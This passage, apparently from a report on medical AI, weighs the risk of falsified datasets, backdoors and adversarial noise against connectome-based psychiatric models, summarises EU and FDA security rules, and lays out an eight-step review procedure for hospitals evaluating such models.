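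Lack of access to a model can hinder only adversarial noise attacks, and even then an attacker can often use a substitute model without knowing the original's weights. Enhancing a dataset or planting a backdoor requires no access to someone else's model.

The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because hardly anyone is looking for them. The real detection rate is unknown, but if the usual checks caught 5% of enhanced datasets, there would be about a 60% chance that ten such datasets all escaped detection.

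The strongest reassuring argument is that clinical use is still distant, and the products cleared so far support it. An attacker can't change a patient's connectome-based diagnosis at a clinic that doesn't make such diagnoses. But the argument doesn't cover enhancement, because a study falsified to make a model look accurate can do harm long before any product exists, by attracting grants, investors and trial participants to a model that doesn't work.

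One concern is that people could manipulate data for financial gain. Finlayson and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argue that healthcare offers unusually strong incentives to do so, because algorithms may come to determine which claims insurers pay and whether a drug trial has succeeded. Wu and colleagues mention that a company could mislead investors by manipulating the data behind a treatment's apparent effect.

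These motives are real, but a dishonest person usually has easier options than altering a connectome. A doctor who wants a larger payment can record a more serious diagnosis, and a researcher can leave out inconvenient participants or change a few symptom scores. Altering 35,778 edges makes sense mainly when someone else requires an algorithm's output as evidence. If insurers required a connectome-based result before paying for a treatment, the incentive to alter scans would increase sharply.

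Shared datasets are a more immediate target for manipulation. Someone can alter one without entering a hospital network, and other researchers may then use the altered data for years. The evidence that such manipulation would work is stronger for enhancement attacks than for backdoor attacks.

Some researchers use worst-case attacks to test how fragile a model is in general, whether or not they expect a real attacker. Heckel and colleagues describe this use in image reconstruction, where small targeted changes to the measurements caused severe errors in images from deep learning methods. Older methods were also sensitive, and there is no conclusive evidence that deep learning is worse. A method that fails an attack test is therefore not necessarily worse than the alternatives. Attack tests also don't reliably predict performance in a new population, as the residual graph network showed.

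The sceptics seem right that adversarial noise is not a pressing threat in 2026, but they seem wrong to dismiss enhancement. A buyer should worry first about whether the developer's evidence is genuine. Protection against altered patient scans becomes urgent once a model's output affects treatment or payment.

### What regulators require

The most explicit rules are in the European Union's AI Act, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Developers must take appropriate measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. Article 10 requires them to keep track of where their data came from. Neither article sets a numerical limit, such as how large a change a model must withstand.

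An amendment has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The rules may change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties wouldn't apply directly. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires makers of medical software to validate it and manage risks, including information security risks. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which covers most connectome models today.

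In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, give reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The FDA explains how to meet these requirements in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025). Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, also from 2025, covers machine learning more directly and lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider. Both documents are recommendations and aren't legally binding.

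In the Cirrus clearance, for example, the maker carried out penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, and the software worked as intended, according to the FDA documents. The documents include no mention of tests with subtly altered scans. Penetration testing is worthwhile, but it can't reveal that someone altered the training data before the software existed.

The FDA cleared Cirrus because it was substantially equivalent to Quicktome, a product already on the market. The first connectome-based test for a psychiatric diagnosis would probably have no such predecessor and would face a fuller review. Even then, a hospital couldn't tell from the clearance how the model performs on its own patients.

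### An order for the checks

The steps below start with checks that take little work and can end the process early. The last column shows which limits have published support and which are based on judgement.

| Step | Evidence to demand | Stop if | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision | Who the patients are, how many are ill, what each result would change, and how well cheaper information predicts the outcome | The scan adds too little to change any decision | Comparison with cheaper information: published advice. "Too little": judgement |
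| 2. Check the analysis | Code that runs, all of a person's scans in one fold, and a complete rerun with shuffled outcomes | Shuffled outcomes give better-than-chance accuracy | Published research on leakage |
| 3. Check the data's origin | A provenance record from the scanner onwards, and raw scans of 10 to 20 people whom the reviewer chooses | Changes since the scan follow the diagnosis and have no innocent explanation, or nobody can supply the scans | Judgement; no published trial of this check |
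| 4. Test on new people | Results from a finished model on two outside datasets that the developer didn't choose | The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is below what step 1 requires | Sample size: published formulas. Required accuracy: judgement |
| 5. Check confounds and groups | Results after matching on motion, site and background, and errors for each group of patients | The accuracy disappears, or one group has much larger errors | Importance of these confounds: published. Acceptable difference: judgement |
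| 6. Repeat the scan | Two scans of each of 100 people, taken close together | More than 10 people get a different diagnosis | Judgement |
| 7. Attack the model | Accuracy curves for targeted and random changes, and a test that leaves out each training site | Changes smaller than those between repeat scans reverse many results, and people outside the trusted staff could make them; or one site controls certain predictions without a medical reason | Accuracy curve: published advice. Limits: judgement |
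| 8. Run it silently | Results for consecutive patients, hidden from their doctors | The number flagged or the confirmed accuracy falls outside a range set in advance | Monitoring: published advice. Range: judgement |

Step 1 comes first because a model can be accurate and free of data manipulation and still not be worth the price of an MRI scan. Wu and colleagues argue that brain-based prediction has to improve on what questionnaires and interviews already provide. The comparison should use the same patients and cross-validation folds for both.

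If a developer refuses step 3 for privacy reasons, the reviewer could examine the scans at the developer's hospital or ask an independent laboratory to recompute the connectomes there. If the developer refuses that too, step 4 is the only good way left to rule out an enhanced dataset, and the hospital considering the model should insist on outside datasets that the developer has never handled.

Step 4 usually needs more patients than developers expect. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 people who have the illness. In a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, reaching that number requires about 1,400 consecutive patients.

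In step 5, the reviewer should ask for the size and direction of the errors as well as correlations. Wu and colleagues describe a model of people's sense of meaning and purpose whose predictions had a correlation of 0.17 with observed scores in African American participants and 0.049 in White participants, yet its errors may have been larger for African American participants. Wu and colleagues also cite research in which models tended to predict lower cognitive scores for African American participants, an error that could deprive patients of treatment or give them the wrong one.

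Step 7 shouldn't reject every model that fails under attack. The calculations for linear models suggest that almost any connectome model of modest accuracy will fail when an attacker can set each edge freely, so requiring complete resistance would rule out nearly all of them. It makes more sense to consider the result alongside a list of who can change the scans. If only a few trusted people can, and a log records every change, a fragile model may be acceptable for a low-risk decision in which a doctor has other evidence. The same model shouldn't be used to decide automatically who receives an expensive treatment.

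The silent run in step 8 also gives a baseline for later monitoring. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* explains that performance can decline because the patients change, the illness becomes more or less common, or doctors start to diagnose it differently. It recommends regularly comparing the model's output with human-labelled cases and retraining the model if performance falls below a preset limit. The new training data may contain new errors or a new backdoor, so the retrained model should go through steps 2 to 8 again before doctors see its results.
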